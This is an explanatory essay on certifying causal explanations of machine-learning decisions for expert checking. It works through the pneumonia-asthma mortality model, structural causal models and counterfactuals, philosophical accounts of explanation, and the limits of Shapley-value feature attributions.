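# Certifying causal explanations of machine-learning decisions for verification by human experts

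## What a causal explanation of a model's decision claims

A causal explanation of a machine-learning decision names the factors that would have changed the decision if someone had changed them. When a bank's model turns down a loan and the bank gives the applicant's debts as the reason, this means, read causally, that the model would have approved the loan if the debts had been smaller and everything else had stayed the same. People act on such explanations, as when an applicant pays down a credit card or a physician overrules a risk score. Certifying an explanation means writing it down with its assumptions and evidence so that someone other than its author can check it. Some of the checking is mathematics or testing, and some requires a person who knows the field, such as medicine or credit.

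### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of its programs produced rules that people could read, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Two decades later Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built a newer kind of model from the project's records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up separate scores for 46 patient features and a few pairs of features, so anyone can see what asthma contributes. The asthma score was negative, which means that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, as it had in the earlier rule.

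According to Caruana and colleagues, pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care was so effective. Using the same hospital database, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, after correction for the other recorded risk factors. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, this lowers the predicted risk to about 8.2%.

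Suppose a physician asks why a patient's score is so low, and the answer is "because of the asthma". That could be a claim about the model or about the world.

As a claim about the model, it means that asthma lowered the predicted score. Anybody with access to the model can check this by changing the asthma entry in the patient's record from yes to no, running the model again and seeing whether the score rises. But *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) lists a feature that counts how many of ten named diseases, including asthma, the patient has. Changing only the asthma entry therefore produces a record that no real patient could have, while changing the count too alters a second feature. A "no" entry also covers every record that never mentions asthma, so it doesn't establish that the patient is free of it.

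As a claim about the world, the answer means that asthma protects people with pneumonia, which physicians know is false. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the project team asked its doctors about the rule, they said that they consider asthma a serious risk factor, and that patients with asthma probably did well because they sought help sooner and got aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the low score to send these patients home would take away the care that kept them alive. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future claims could safely use the same score, because the insurer only needs to know who will survive under the care that hospitals already give.

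Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that "explanation" in this field generally means an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) makes the same distinction but allows that the structure of the data can also be a proper target of explanation. Both targets are legitimate, but it is a mistake to treat an explanation of a model as an explanation of what it predicts, such as a disease.

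This has also happened outside pneumonia prediction. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a British model of death from covid-19 in which current smoking lowered the predicted hazard. The model's developers warned against reading it causally, but policy-makers at first did, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding measures.

### The causal model behind the records

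To say exactly what went wrong with asthma, we need to describe how the records came about. A structural causal model does this with a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation determines the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents everything else that affects it. Here is one for the asthma case, with invented numbers. Asthma is 1 or 0, care is measured by intensity, and higher values of danger are worse.

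care = 1 + 4 × asthma + noise in care

danger = 6 + 2 × asthma − care + noise in danger

The causal graph of these equations is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The arrows run from asthma to care, from asthma to danger, and from care to danger. Care is a mediator, a variable that lies on a path from a cause to its effect and passes on part of the influence.

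For an average patient, both noise terms are zero. If the patient has asthma, care is 5 and danger is 3. Without asthma, care is 1 and danger is 5. A model trained on asthma and danger, but not care, will learn to predict danger 2 points lower for patients with asthma, and its predictions will be good.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The notation is do(care = 1), and in the equations it means striking out the line for care and writing 1 in its place, which is roughly what sending everybody home would do. Danger is now 7 with asthma and 5 without. The effect of asthma has gone from −2 to +2, although nothing about the disease has changed. (There is a sense in which "asthma protects" holds even in these equations: as long as hospitals keep treating asthma as an emergency, patients who have it end up in less danger. That is no help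 to a hospital deciding whether to stop.)

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case, such as this patient's, had something been different. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, gives the three standard steps as abduction, action and prediction. Say the patient had asthma, received care of 6, and reached a danger of 3.

Abduction infers the noise. The equation for care gives 5 for a patient with asthma, and this patient got 6, so the noise in care is 1. The equation for danger gives 6 + 2 − 6 = 2, and the patient's danger was 3, so the noise in danger is also 1. These two noise values represent whatever was peculiar to this patient. Action then changes the variable in question, for instance by setting care to 1. Prediction recomputes danger with the same noise, which gives 6 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 8.

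| The same patient | Asthma | Care | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Without asthma, care following its usual equation | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| With asthma, care set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Without asthma, care set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

If this patient had not had asthma, the outcome would have been 5, which is worse than what happened, because the hospital would have given less care. With care set to 1 in both cases, asthma makes the outcome worse by 2. Both comparisons are true, but reporting only one of them to the physician may well be misleading.

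For claims about the model, the same steps take little work. Karimi, who argues that explanation needs a causal model, uses separate notation for the predictive model and the causal model of the world. Karimi also treats a neural network as a causal system in its own right, with its layers and outputs as the variables and the given input in place of noise. The software already contains the equations, so computing a counterfactual only requires running it again. For claims about the world, someone has to supply the equations, and different equations that fit the same records can give different answers for the same patient.

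### Confounders and colliders in the same hospital

The equations above leave out how severe the pneumonia was on arrival. Severity leads to both more care and more deaths, so it is a confounder, a common cause that makes care and death vary together even if neither affects the other. An analyst who estimates the benefit of care from the records without accounting for severity will underestimate it and may even find care harmful.

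van Geloven and colleagues give a real case with numbers, from a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk. For a woman who smokes and takes medication for blood pressure, with the other inputs set to particular values, the model predicts an 11% risk over five years. Change the medication entry to "no" and the prediction is 8%. As a claim about the model this is exactly right. As advice to stop the tablets it would be dreadful, since the likely reason for the gap is earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include and which lead both to the prescription and to the disease.

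A collider is the reverse arrangement, a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can create an association between its causes. Hospital admission is a collider here. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) acknowledge in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, the study behind the project's rule-learning program, that their database held only inpatients. If doctors admitted patients with mild pneumonia who had asthma but sent home equally mild cases without it, only the mild cases with asthma entered the database. The inpatients with asthma would then tend to have milder pneumonia and would appear to be at lower risk, even if intensive care had no effect. Adjusting for the recorded vital signs and blood tests corrects for this only as far as they capture how ill patients were.

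The accepted story therefore has a rival, and we cannot tell from the records how much of the 20% each explains. None of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received. The doctors' account is good, but it rests on their knowledge of how hospitals behave rather than on the data. Cooper and colleagues explain why better data are unlikely. The ideal would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but it would be unethical because some very ill people would end up at home. They instead made the explicit assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, which is false for patients with asthma.

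### What a certificate would contain

Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from the testing company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz, describe certification in general as an independent third party confirming that a product, person or process meets set requirements. For an explanation, the certificate has to state a claim, the assumptions behind it, the scope within which it holds, the evidence, and who or what can check that evidence. Filled in for asthma, the two claims have little in common:

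| | About the model | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Changing the asthma entry from no to yes lowers the predicted risk | With care held the same, asthma raises a pneumonia patient's danger |
| Assumptions | The hospital runs this exact model; the disease count stays as it was | The causal graph is right; no important common cause is missing |
| Scope | This version of the model, and records like those in the test | Adults with pneumonia, in hospital or at home |
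| Evidence | The model's asthma score, or repeated runs | Medical knowledge, and studies that record treatment |
| Checker | Anyone with the model | A physician who knows how hospitals treat asthma |

*BlockCert* (2025) is a working example of the left-hand column, though for a different kind of claim. It certifies simplified copies of the parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The certificate is a file that records the data used, how closely the copy matches the original and on how much of the data, and cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that reveal any change to the files. An independent verifier can reload everything, recompute the figures and compare the hashes without having to trust the person who made the certificate.

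How much a checker can establish depends on the kind of evidence. A proof covers every case within its scope. If a model only adds up separate scores, and no pair score involves asthma, then switching the asthma entry changes the total by the same amount for every possible patient, so one subtraction gives the sign of that change for all of them. This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks. Some programs try to prove which input features are responsible for a network's prediction, but they may be unable to decide about some features, a possibility that the definition in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) allows for.

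One could switch the asthma entry in each of the 4,352 test records, feed the records to the project's old neural network and count how often the predicted risk fell. This experiment would be easy and convincing, but it would cover only the cases that somebody thought to test. The project's researchers decided against using the network on patients, although it was their most accurate model, because they could not tell what else it had picked up besides asthma. The 2015 model later showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the original project had noticed neither.

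Experts can supply facts that are in neither the model nor the records, such as which patients a hospital rushes to intensive care. But expert judgement is the least repeatable kind of evidence, since another panel of doctors might give a different account, and it is rarely quantified. Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing their model by setting the asthma score to zero or having an expert redraw it as positive, and they leave the expert to decide how positive. Winter and colleagues concede that trust in the auditors' competence and experience is crucial to most certification anyway.

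### The state of certification

No established scheme seems to certify causal explanations themselves. Winter and colleagues' catalogue for auditors covers the software security, data quality, performance and ethics of whole applications, and only low-risk ones. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) write that explainable AI produces feature scores but no certificate for them.

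Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts certify how well a system performs and stop trying to explain opaque models after the fact. They reason that such an explanation is a second, simpler model. If it matched the original completely, the original would not have been opaque, and if it does not, nobody knows how much to trust it.

However, Shakhovska and colleagues prove that no performance test run beforehand can detect certain failures. They consider an input that is always zero in the test data. One model ignores the input and the other gives it a large weight, so the two make identical predictions on every test case but behave differently once the input is no longer zero. The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not how common they are in practice. A plausible example is a "treated at home" column in the pneumonia records. It would be zero for all 14,199 patients, so no test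 on those records could distinguish a model that ignores the column from one that gives it a badly wrong weight. Someone who reads the weights could tell the models apart before the hospital sends anyone home.

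## What a sound basis for causal explanation requires

Reading a model's weights yields true statements about the model, but those statements may explain nothing. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation needs besides truth, and much of the work on explaining machine learning draws on that debate.

### The flagpole and its shadow

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means deducing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the deduction must be valid, its premises must be true, and at least one premise must be a law of nature without which the deduction would fail. Such a deduction shows that the event was to be expected.

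Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, returns to a familiar counterexample. A flagpole 10 metres tall casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun stands 45 degrees above the horizon. Any two of these three numbers, together with the fact that light travels in straight lines, give the third. Deducing the length of the shadow from the pole and the sun explains why the shadow is that long. Deducing the height of the pole from the shadow and the sun is just as valid and uses the same law, but it doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. (Presumably somebody ordered a 10-metre pole.)

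Correlation is also not enough for a causal explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a falling barometer, which lets us predict a storm but does not explain it. Similarly, a machine-learning model trained on shadows could predict the heights of flagpoles perfectly, but its accuracy would not show that a flagpole's height causes the length of its shadow rather than the reverse.

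Woodward's remedy is to say that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X, because otherwise a change in Y would not show that X causes it. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, and replacing the sun with a lamp at another angle also changes it. But putting up a barrier that cuts the shadow short does not change the pole's height.

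On this account, an explanation must let us answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions, about how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) applies the test to a man who takes birth control pills and fails to get pregnant. No man who takes the pills gets pregnant, so we can validly deduce that he won't, but he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. An explanation of a refused loan can have the same fault. "The model refuses every tenant who owes more than 200,000" may be true, but if the model also refuses homeowners with such debts, being a tenant makes no difference to the outcome.

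The relationship in an explanation must hold over some range of interventions, but it need not be a law of nature. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far you stretch it, until you stretch it too far and it breaks. The range is part of the explanation's claim and belongs under scope on a certificate.

An obvious objection is that the definition is circular, because intervening is itself a way of causing something. Woodward grants that the definition won't satisfy anyone puzzled about causal direction itself, and looks for a further basis in patterns of statistical independence. Elliott and Lange, in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, doubt that those patterns can supply one. The circularity does little harm when checking explanations, since a person can shorten a flagpole without a theory of what causation ultimately is.

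### Karimi's two theorems

Karimi asks for much more than Woodward does. Karimi argues that explainable AI has a ground truth, meaning a correct explanation against which to compare the others, and that this is the true causal model of the system. On this view, every method in the field is an attempt to answer one of six questions about that model. Researchers often blame their disagreements about explainable AI on the lack of any such ground truth.

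| Subject | Questions | What an answer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate it? | Observations |
| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Interventions |
| Decision | Why this decision for this input? Why would it differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactuals |

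An answer counts as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts. Karimi's first theorem is that the true model is enough to answer all six questions, provided that its graph has no loops and there are no unmeasured confounders. The model's equations and noise distribution determine what we will observe and what any intervention will do, and abduction, action and prediction give every counterfactual. The theorem is correct but unsurprising, because Karimi defines a right answer as whatever the true model yields.

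The second theorem is that the true model is also necessary. Any causal model that differs from it, even in a single equation or in the distribution of the noise, gets at least one of the six questions wrong. The proof assumes that the questions are "separating", which means that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six. The theorem is just this assumption applied to the case where one of the two models is the true one, so the result depends on whether the assumption holds.

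Karimi defends it for causal graphs that imply the same associations in the data. Such graphs differ in the direction of at least one arrow, and an intervention there would reveal the difference. The defence doesn't extend to equations. In the pneumonia example, danger = 6 + 2 × asthma − care + noise, and we can replace the noise with twice a noise term that is half as large. This changes both the equation and the noise distribution, so by the theorem one of the six answers must be wrong. Yet both versions fit the same records, predict the same result for every intervention and give the same counterfactual for every patient. A patient whose noise was 1 now has a noise of ½, which the equation doubles back to 1.

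Only the question about underlying factors could distinguish the two versions, and only if a complete answer must report the noise in its original units. Under that requirement, a complete answer would have to give the causal model itself, so it is trivial that the model is needed to answer the question.

The claim that a fully correct causal model is necessary also depends on wanting answers to all six questions. A model with an error in it can still answer five of them correctly, and an applicant who has been refused a loan cares about only two. Karimi's longer proof in the appendix shows, for each question, that statistical associations alone are not enough. This supports requiring some causal knowledge, but not complete causal knowledge.

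Even this argument is too pessimistic for questions about the predictive model. Karimi's proof assumes that an analyst can only observe inputs and outputs, in which case a confounder might mislead them. But anyone with the software can change the inputs.

### Explaining one decision by querying the model

It is enough for the quantity in question to be identifiable, which is a weaker condition than Karimi's. A quantity is identifiable if every causal model consistent with the data and the stated assumptions gives the same value for it, even if the models differ in every other respect. This condition is easy to meet for software that we can run.

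In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) applies Woodward's idea of a cause to the predictive model alone. In the paper's example, a bank's model turns down an applicant called Sara. To find out whether her income was a cause, we change only her income in the model's input and see whether any other value reverses the decision. We don't need to know how income, age and suburb are related among real people.

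Baron also uses the word "certification" and distinguishes two grades of it. Basic causal certification guarantees that everything a method reports is genuine causal information about the model. Complete causal certification guarantees that the method reports all the causes. The usual counterfactual methods search for the smallest changes to the inputs that would have flipped the decision. They meet the basic standard because each change they report would have flipped it, but they fall short of the complete standard because they report only the smallest changes. Baron imagines a crooked bank that measures the size of changes so that any change of race counts as larger than any change of income, savings or debt. Every explanation from this bank would be true, but none would mention race, even if changing race alone would have got the applicant the loan.

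The complete grade takes a lot of computation. Inputs can matter in combination without mattering singly, and a model with 46 inputs, like the one for pneumonia, has about 70 trillion possible combinations of them, not counting the different values to try for each input. The basic grade is fairly easy to get, because Baron counts any group of inputs that jointly flips the decision as a cause, even a group of twenty or more. Shoe size would then count as part of a cause if it were changed along with income. A certificate should therefore also show that no smaller group would have flipped the decision.

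Even with full access to the model, we still have to decide what to ask. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) use a toy classifier that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. If we ask which of these two facts would have changed the decision however we altered it, the answer is neither, because the classifier still picks the cinema if the day is mild or if the friend prefers climbing. If we ask what change would have been enough, the answer is a hot day, when the classifier picks the beach. Both answers are right. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give an explanation, build it only from facts of the case, and guarantee that altering those facts in any way changes the decision. They identify five distinct types of counterfactual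 explanation.

Karimi is right, then, that a ground truth exists here. The toy classifier has nine possible inputs, so a table of its outputs is enough to answer every such question, but not to decide which question the explanation should answer.

### The ideal and its users

Karimi anticipates the objection that the theorems' requirements are impossible to meet, and describes the theorems as a "normative ideal". Karimi compares them to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor a given problem allows, which people try to approximate but hardly ever have. For practical use, Karimi recommends partial causal models built from what people in the field already know.

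The comparison is somewhat too favourable to causal models. We can rank two predictors by testing them on fresh data, without seeing the ideal one. Two causal models that fit the records equally well may also fit fresh records of the same kind equally well, and then only an experiment or outside knowledge can distinguish them. Karimi lists how far errors in an approximate causal model carry over into the explanations as an open research question. Karimi also concedes that correlation-based scores may be enough for spotting patterns or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge required depends on what the user wants to do. This position seems more defensible, and it is much weaker than the second theorem.

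Karimi also reports another objection, that people don't reason in structural equations. They think about objects and forces, and they ask what would have happened if this object hadn't been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently. The question about the reasonable person is familiar from negligence cases, but it is hard to express as setting a particular variable to a particular value. Karimi proposes adding layers of higher-level variables through causal abstraction, but admits that this research is unfinished.

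The objection matters to anyone who wants experts to check explanations. A physician asked to confirm what happens under do(care = 1) has to decide what that would mean in practice. It could mean no oxygen, no antibiotics, or a bed at home with a nurse calling twice a day. The patient's prospects differ in each case, so there is no claim to confirm until somebody chooses one.

The level of detail raises a similar problem. Critics quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that if a better explanation is one that answers more what-if questions, the most detailed explanation is always the best. For a neural network, that would be the full list of weights, which determines the output for every input but is of no use to a physician. Karimi likewise argues that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people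 use.

### Explanations that guide action

So far the applicant has only wanted to know why. Once she acts on the explanation, the world outside the software matters again. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, works this out with a small loan system:

savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit

The bank approves the loan if income + 5 × savings is more than 225,000.

People with savings above a million also rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, and a predictive model could well learn to approve anyone with a box. "You would have been approved with a deposit box" might then be true of that model, but renting a box does not make an applicant creditworthy, and Beckers calls the advice absurd.

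An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a total of 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. If her savings stay fixed, she needs an income just over 100,000. But her savings depend on her income, so each extra unit of income adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total, and an income just over 85,000 is enough. Beckers points out that an applicant who hears only the lower figure may think her savings don't matter, spend some of them, and still be denied the loan.

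Beckers's solution is to have the explanation list the variables that nobody may intervene on. Here that means savings, which must keep depending on income as usual. This differs from holding savings fixed, which would itself be an intervention. The full explanation is that the bank refused her because her income was 75,000 rather than just over 85,000, given her initial deposit of 2,500, and provided that she does not intervene on her savings.

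Many methods avoid these complications by assuming that no input affects another. Beckers proves that this assumption makes the different kinds of counterfactual explanation equivalent, along with the different senses in which an input can be sufficient for a decision. The assumption is harmless inside the software, where typing in a higher income doesn't change the savings entry, but it is false in the applicant's life, where income affects savings. Explanations that rely on it therefore miss the difference between 100,000 and 85,000.

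Beckers assumes a perfectly known causal model without any randomness, which nobody has. The example needs much less. The bank sets the approval rule, so the only thing left to find out is how income affects savings. But if this applicant would save a tenth of any extra income instead of three tenths, she would need an income of almost 91,700, and the bank would refuse her again at 85,000. A credit analyst may know what people save on average, but probably not what she will save.

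### Extracting the causal model from the predictive model

Researchers have developed ways to extract structural equations from trained networks. Buijsman argues in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that the results can suggest new explanations but that nobody should adopt them as they stand. The extracted equations will often fail to account for confounders and colliders, and some of the graphs will be wrong because predictive models tend to violate physical laws such as the conservation of energy.

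Buijsman's stock example of a misleading correlation is that ice cream sales and drownings both rise in good weather. A network may predict drownings well from ice cream sales, and a flawless extraction would then produce an arrow from ice cream to drowning that correctly describes the network.

Methods designed to find causal graphs also make mistakes. Buijsman describes one that trains many neural networks, each restricted to the arrows of one candidate graph, and keeps the graph whose simulated data are hardest to distinguish from the real data. In 100 runs it found one true arrow 54 times and the same arrow reversed 35 times. One false arrow appeared in 95 of the runs, so a result that recurs can still be wrong. An ordinary predictive model is trained only to predict, so there is even less reason to trust arrows derived from it.

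### Five requirements

A sound explanation can do without the complete causal model, but not without the following.

1. It names its target system. Changing Sara's age flips the bank's decision, and anyone with the software can confirm it, but Sara cannot make herself older or younger.

2. Its variables are ones that the expert understands. A radiologist can say whether there is fluid in a lung, but has no opinion about the brightness of a single pixel.

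3. Its interventions have a definite meaning. "If your income were 10,000 higher" is incomplete until the bank adds whether savings stay fixed, follow income, or are free for the applicant to spend. The change must also be one that somebody could make without affecting the outcome by another route.

4. The quantity it reports is identifiable from the available data and the stated assumptions. Without further assumptions, the pneumonia records cannot supply the effect of asthma with care held the same, because they leave out treatment.

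5. There is a test that it could fail, and its author says beforehand which result would count against it. For the loan, the bank can enter an income of 85,001 with savings of 28,000, and if the software still refuses, the explanation is wrong about the software. The claim about savings takes longer to test, because someone has to follow applicants whose incomes rise and see how much of the increase they keep.

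## Why feature attributions do not reveal a causal graph

Many explanations of a model's decision are feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its share in the model's output but do not show what would have changed the decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count them among the main ways people see what a complex model does. A credit analyst who sees a chart with a long bar for debts and a short bar for age might mistake each bar for a causal arrow from that feature to the outcome.

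*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this reading with a diagram for lung cancer. Smoking, body mass index and a genetic variant each have an arrow to the disease, and no arrow connects one risk factor to another. But in the graph that the paper takes from medical research, smoking and body mass index are mediators, so one risk factor acts partly through another.

### What the Shapley formula leaves open

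The best-known attributions are Shapley values. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payout is a prediction. The score of feature j is

φ(j) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out j, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the prediction we would make if we knew only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when we learn j on top of S. The first bracket is a weight. If we reveal the features one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

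φ(1) = ½ [ v(1) − v(nothing) ] + ½ [ v(1 and 2) − v(2) ]

The scores of all the features add up to the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction.

The formula works for any v, so a score's meaning depends on what v measures. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses a v that measures the bias remaining when an analysis of a treatment adjusts only for the variables in S. Its scores show how much each variable contributes to confounding and do not explain a prediction.

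Even when v is a prediction, its value can depend on how the software fills in missing features. A model with 46 inputs cannot run on only three, so the software fills in the other 43, usually many times, and averages the resulting predictions. Conditional averaging draws the missing values from cases that match this one on the known features, while marginal averaging draws them from all cases. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which features in real data rarely are.

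*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum, 2020) argues for marginal averaging. Its example has two coins that always land the same way, each showing 1 or 0 with equal probability. The model ignores the second coin and outputs the first coin's value, so f(x1, x2) = x1. On this toss, both coins show 1.

| | Conditional averaging | Marginal averaging |
|---|---|---|
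| v(nothing) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(coin 1) | 1 | 1 |
| v(coin 2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of coin 1 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Score of coin 2 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 | ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |

Conditional averaging gives the second coin half of the credit, although the model never uses it. The score does measure something real, because the second coin predicts the output as well as the first does. But a bank's auditor who saw a score of 0.25 for an applicant's race could not conclude that the bank's model uses race.

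### Inputs as causes

The argument for marginal averaging depends on distinguishing the real features of a person or thing from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The numbers normally match the features, but we can enter other numbers instead. If we overwrite one input, the other inputs stay as they were, so we should average over their usual values and not over the values that tend to accompany the new entry. The marginal average is therefore the expected output after do(X = x), where X is the input we overwrite. Janzing and colleagues need to assume only that a program's inputs cause its output, however the real features affect each other.

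This reverses the official justification of SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Its inventors, Lundberg and Lee, defined the scores by conditional averaging in 2017 and used marginal averages as an approximation only because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the scores should have been defined by marginal averages, and they warn against "improved" versions of SHAP that approximate conditional averages more closely.

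The argument is convincing as an account of what drives a piece of software. But the marginal scores are also called "interventional", which suggests that they describe what happens when somebody changes the patient. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) point out in *FADO* that these scores match interventions in the world only under a flat causal graph, in which no feature affects any other, as in the lung cancer graph with three separate arrows.

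The usual objection to marginal averaging is that it gives the model impossible inputs. To compute v(coin 2), the software has to run the model on inputs where one coin shows 0 and the other shows 1, which never happens. In the pneumonia data, marginal averaging would create records of patients who have asthma but a disease count of zero. Training does not constrain a model's outputs for such records, so those outputs may be arbitrary.

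How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. Compare the model above with one that outputs the second coin. The two models agree on every record that can occur, but marginal averaging gives the coins scores of 0.5 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 0.5 for the second. This difference may not matter to someone who cares only about today's records. But if the second coin's sensor breaks and reports 0 from then on, the second model fails and the first does not. Conditional averaging gives both models the same scores, so nobody could have used those scores to foresee which model would fail. Marginal averaging seems the better choice for a certificate about the software, as long as its stated scope includes the fact that some of the inputs were impossible.

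Marginal scores don't show what would have changed a decision. If a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, a feature's marginal score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In Beckers's example, a bank adds income to five times savings and compares the total with a threshold. If we use marginal scores to explain the total, an applicant with average income gets an income score of 0, even if a modest raise would have got her the loan. Janzing and colleagues accept this consequence because their scores explain why an output differs from the average. That is reasonable to ask, but the applicant wants to know what would have got her the loan.

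### Different graphs, same scores

The scores also can't show how the features affect each other. In slides on causal versions of Shapley values, Bucur (2025) compares several causal graphs that fit the same statistical relationship between two features. Here is the comparison for a loan, with invented numbers.

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by 5 × savings and ignores income, with both measured in thousands relative to the average. On average, applicants have an extra 0.3 thousand in savings for each extra thousand of income. One applicant's income is 10 above average and her savings are 4 above average, so her score is 20 above average.

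Marginal averaging attributes 0 to income and 20 to savings. With conditional averaging, we would expect savings of 3 and a score of 15 from her income alone, so income gets ½(15 − 0) + ½(20 − 20) = 7.5 and savings get the remaining 12.5.

Income and savings could be linked because people save part of their pay, because savings earn interest, or because older people tend to have more of both. Either calculation would give the same scores in all three cases, because the model and the averages would be the same. Since different causal graphs can produce identical scores, nobody can infer the graph from the scores, however much data the bank has.

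The causal variants of Shapley values give different scores for different graphs, but only because someone supplies the graph. Asymmetric Shapley values keep conditional averaging and use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If income affects savings, we always reveal income first, and income scores 15 and savings 5. If savings affect income, we reveal savings first, and income scores 0 and savings 20.

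Causal Shapley values keep all the orders but redefine v as the model's expected output after an intervention on the real features. If people save part of their pay, raising someone's income raises her savings, and income gets 7.5. If savings affect income instead, or if age accounts for the whole link between them, raising her income does not change her savings, and income gets 0.

### The patient who ate breakfast

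The loan example assumes that the features are possible causes of the outcome. In medicine they are often its effects, such as symptoms and test results, and the scores can then be badly misleading. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who was supposed to fast before a blood test for diabetes but had breakfast. Their simplified equation for the glucose reading is

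G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

C is the number of grams of carbohydrate in the breakfast and averages 60. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so a patient's chance of having diabetes is 15% whatever he ate.

Suppose the reading is 130. After 60 g of carbohydrate, we would expect 85 + 24 = 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. The reading is about halfway between them and favours diabetes by a factor of about 1.5. The odds before the test were 15 to 85, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives a probability of diabetes of about 21%. After 110 g, we would expect 129 without diabetes and 169 with it. Breakfast alone accounts for the reading almost perfectly, and the probability of diabetes falls to about 0.01%.

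So among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are much less likely to have diabetes. A good model will learn this and predict correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

The association is collider bias, since breakfast and diabetes both raise the glucose reading. Statisticians call breakfast a suppressor variable because it does not predict the outcome by itself but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Ordinary Shapley values pick up the association because one term in the formula adds breakfast when glucose is already known. With conditional averaging, the patient who ate 110 g gets a score of about −9 percentage points for breakfast. The term that adds breakfast without glucose is zero, so the whole score comes from collider bias.

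The same thing can happen to a real risk factor. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both conditions raise the patient's current glucose and average blood sugar. The ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index look protective. This is arguably worse than the breakfast case, because a physician who saw the chart might reject a good model or believe that a high body mass index protects against diabetes.

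One way out is to score each feature alone, without considering the others. But some features matter only in combination. If an outcome occurs exactly when two fair coins differ, neither coin on its own says anything about it. (Martin and Haufe's own example for this is the product of two coins that show 0 or 1. It doesn't quite work, because a 1 on either coin raises the expected product from ¼ to ½.)

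Their solution, cc-Shapley, keeps the combinations but intervenes on the other features instead of observing them. To score breakfast in the context of glucose, we imagine setting the patient's glucose to 130 from outside, perhaps with a drip. The reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so it carries no information about either. Learning what the patient ate then leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%, so breakfast scores 0. Martin and Haufe prove that if no open path in the causal graph connects a feature to the outcome, intervening on other features cannot open one, and the feature's score is zero.

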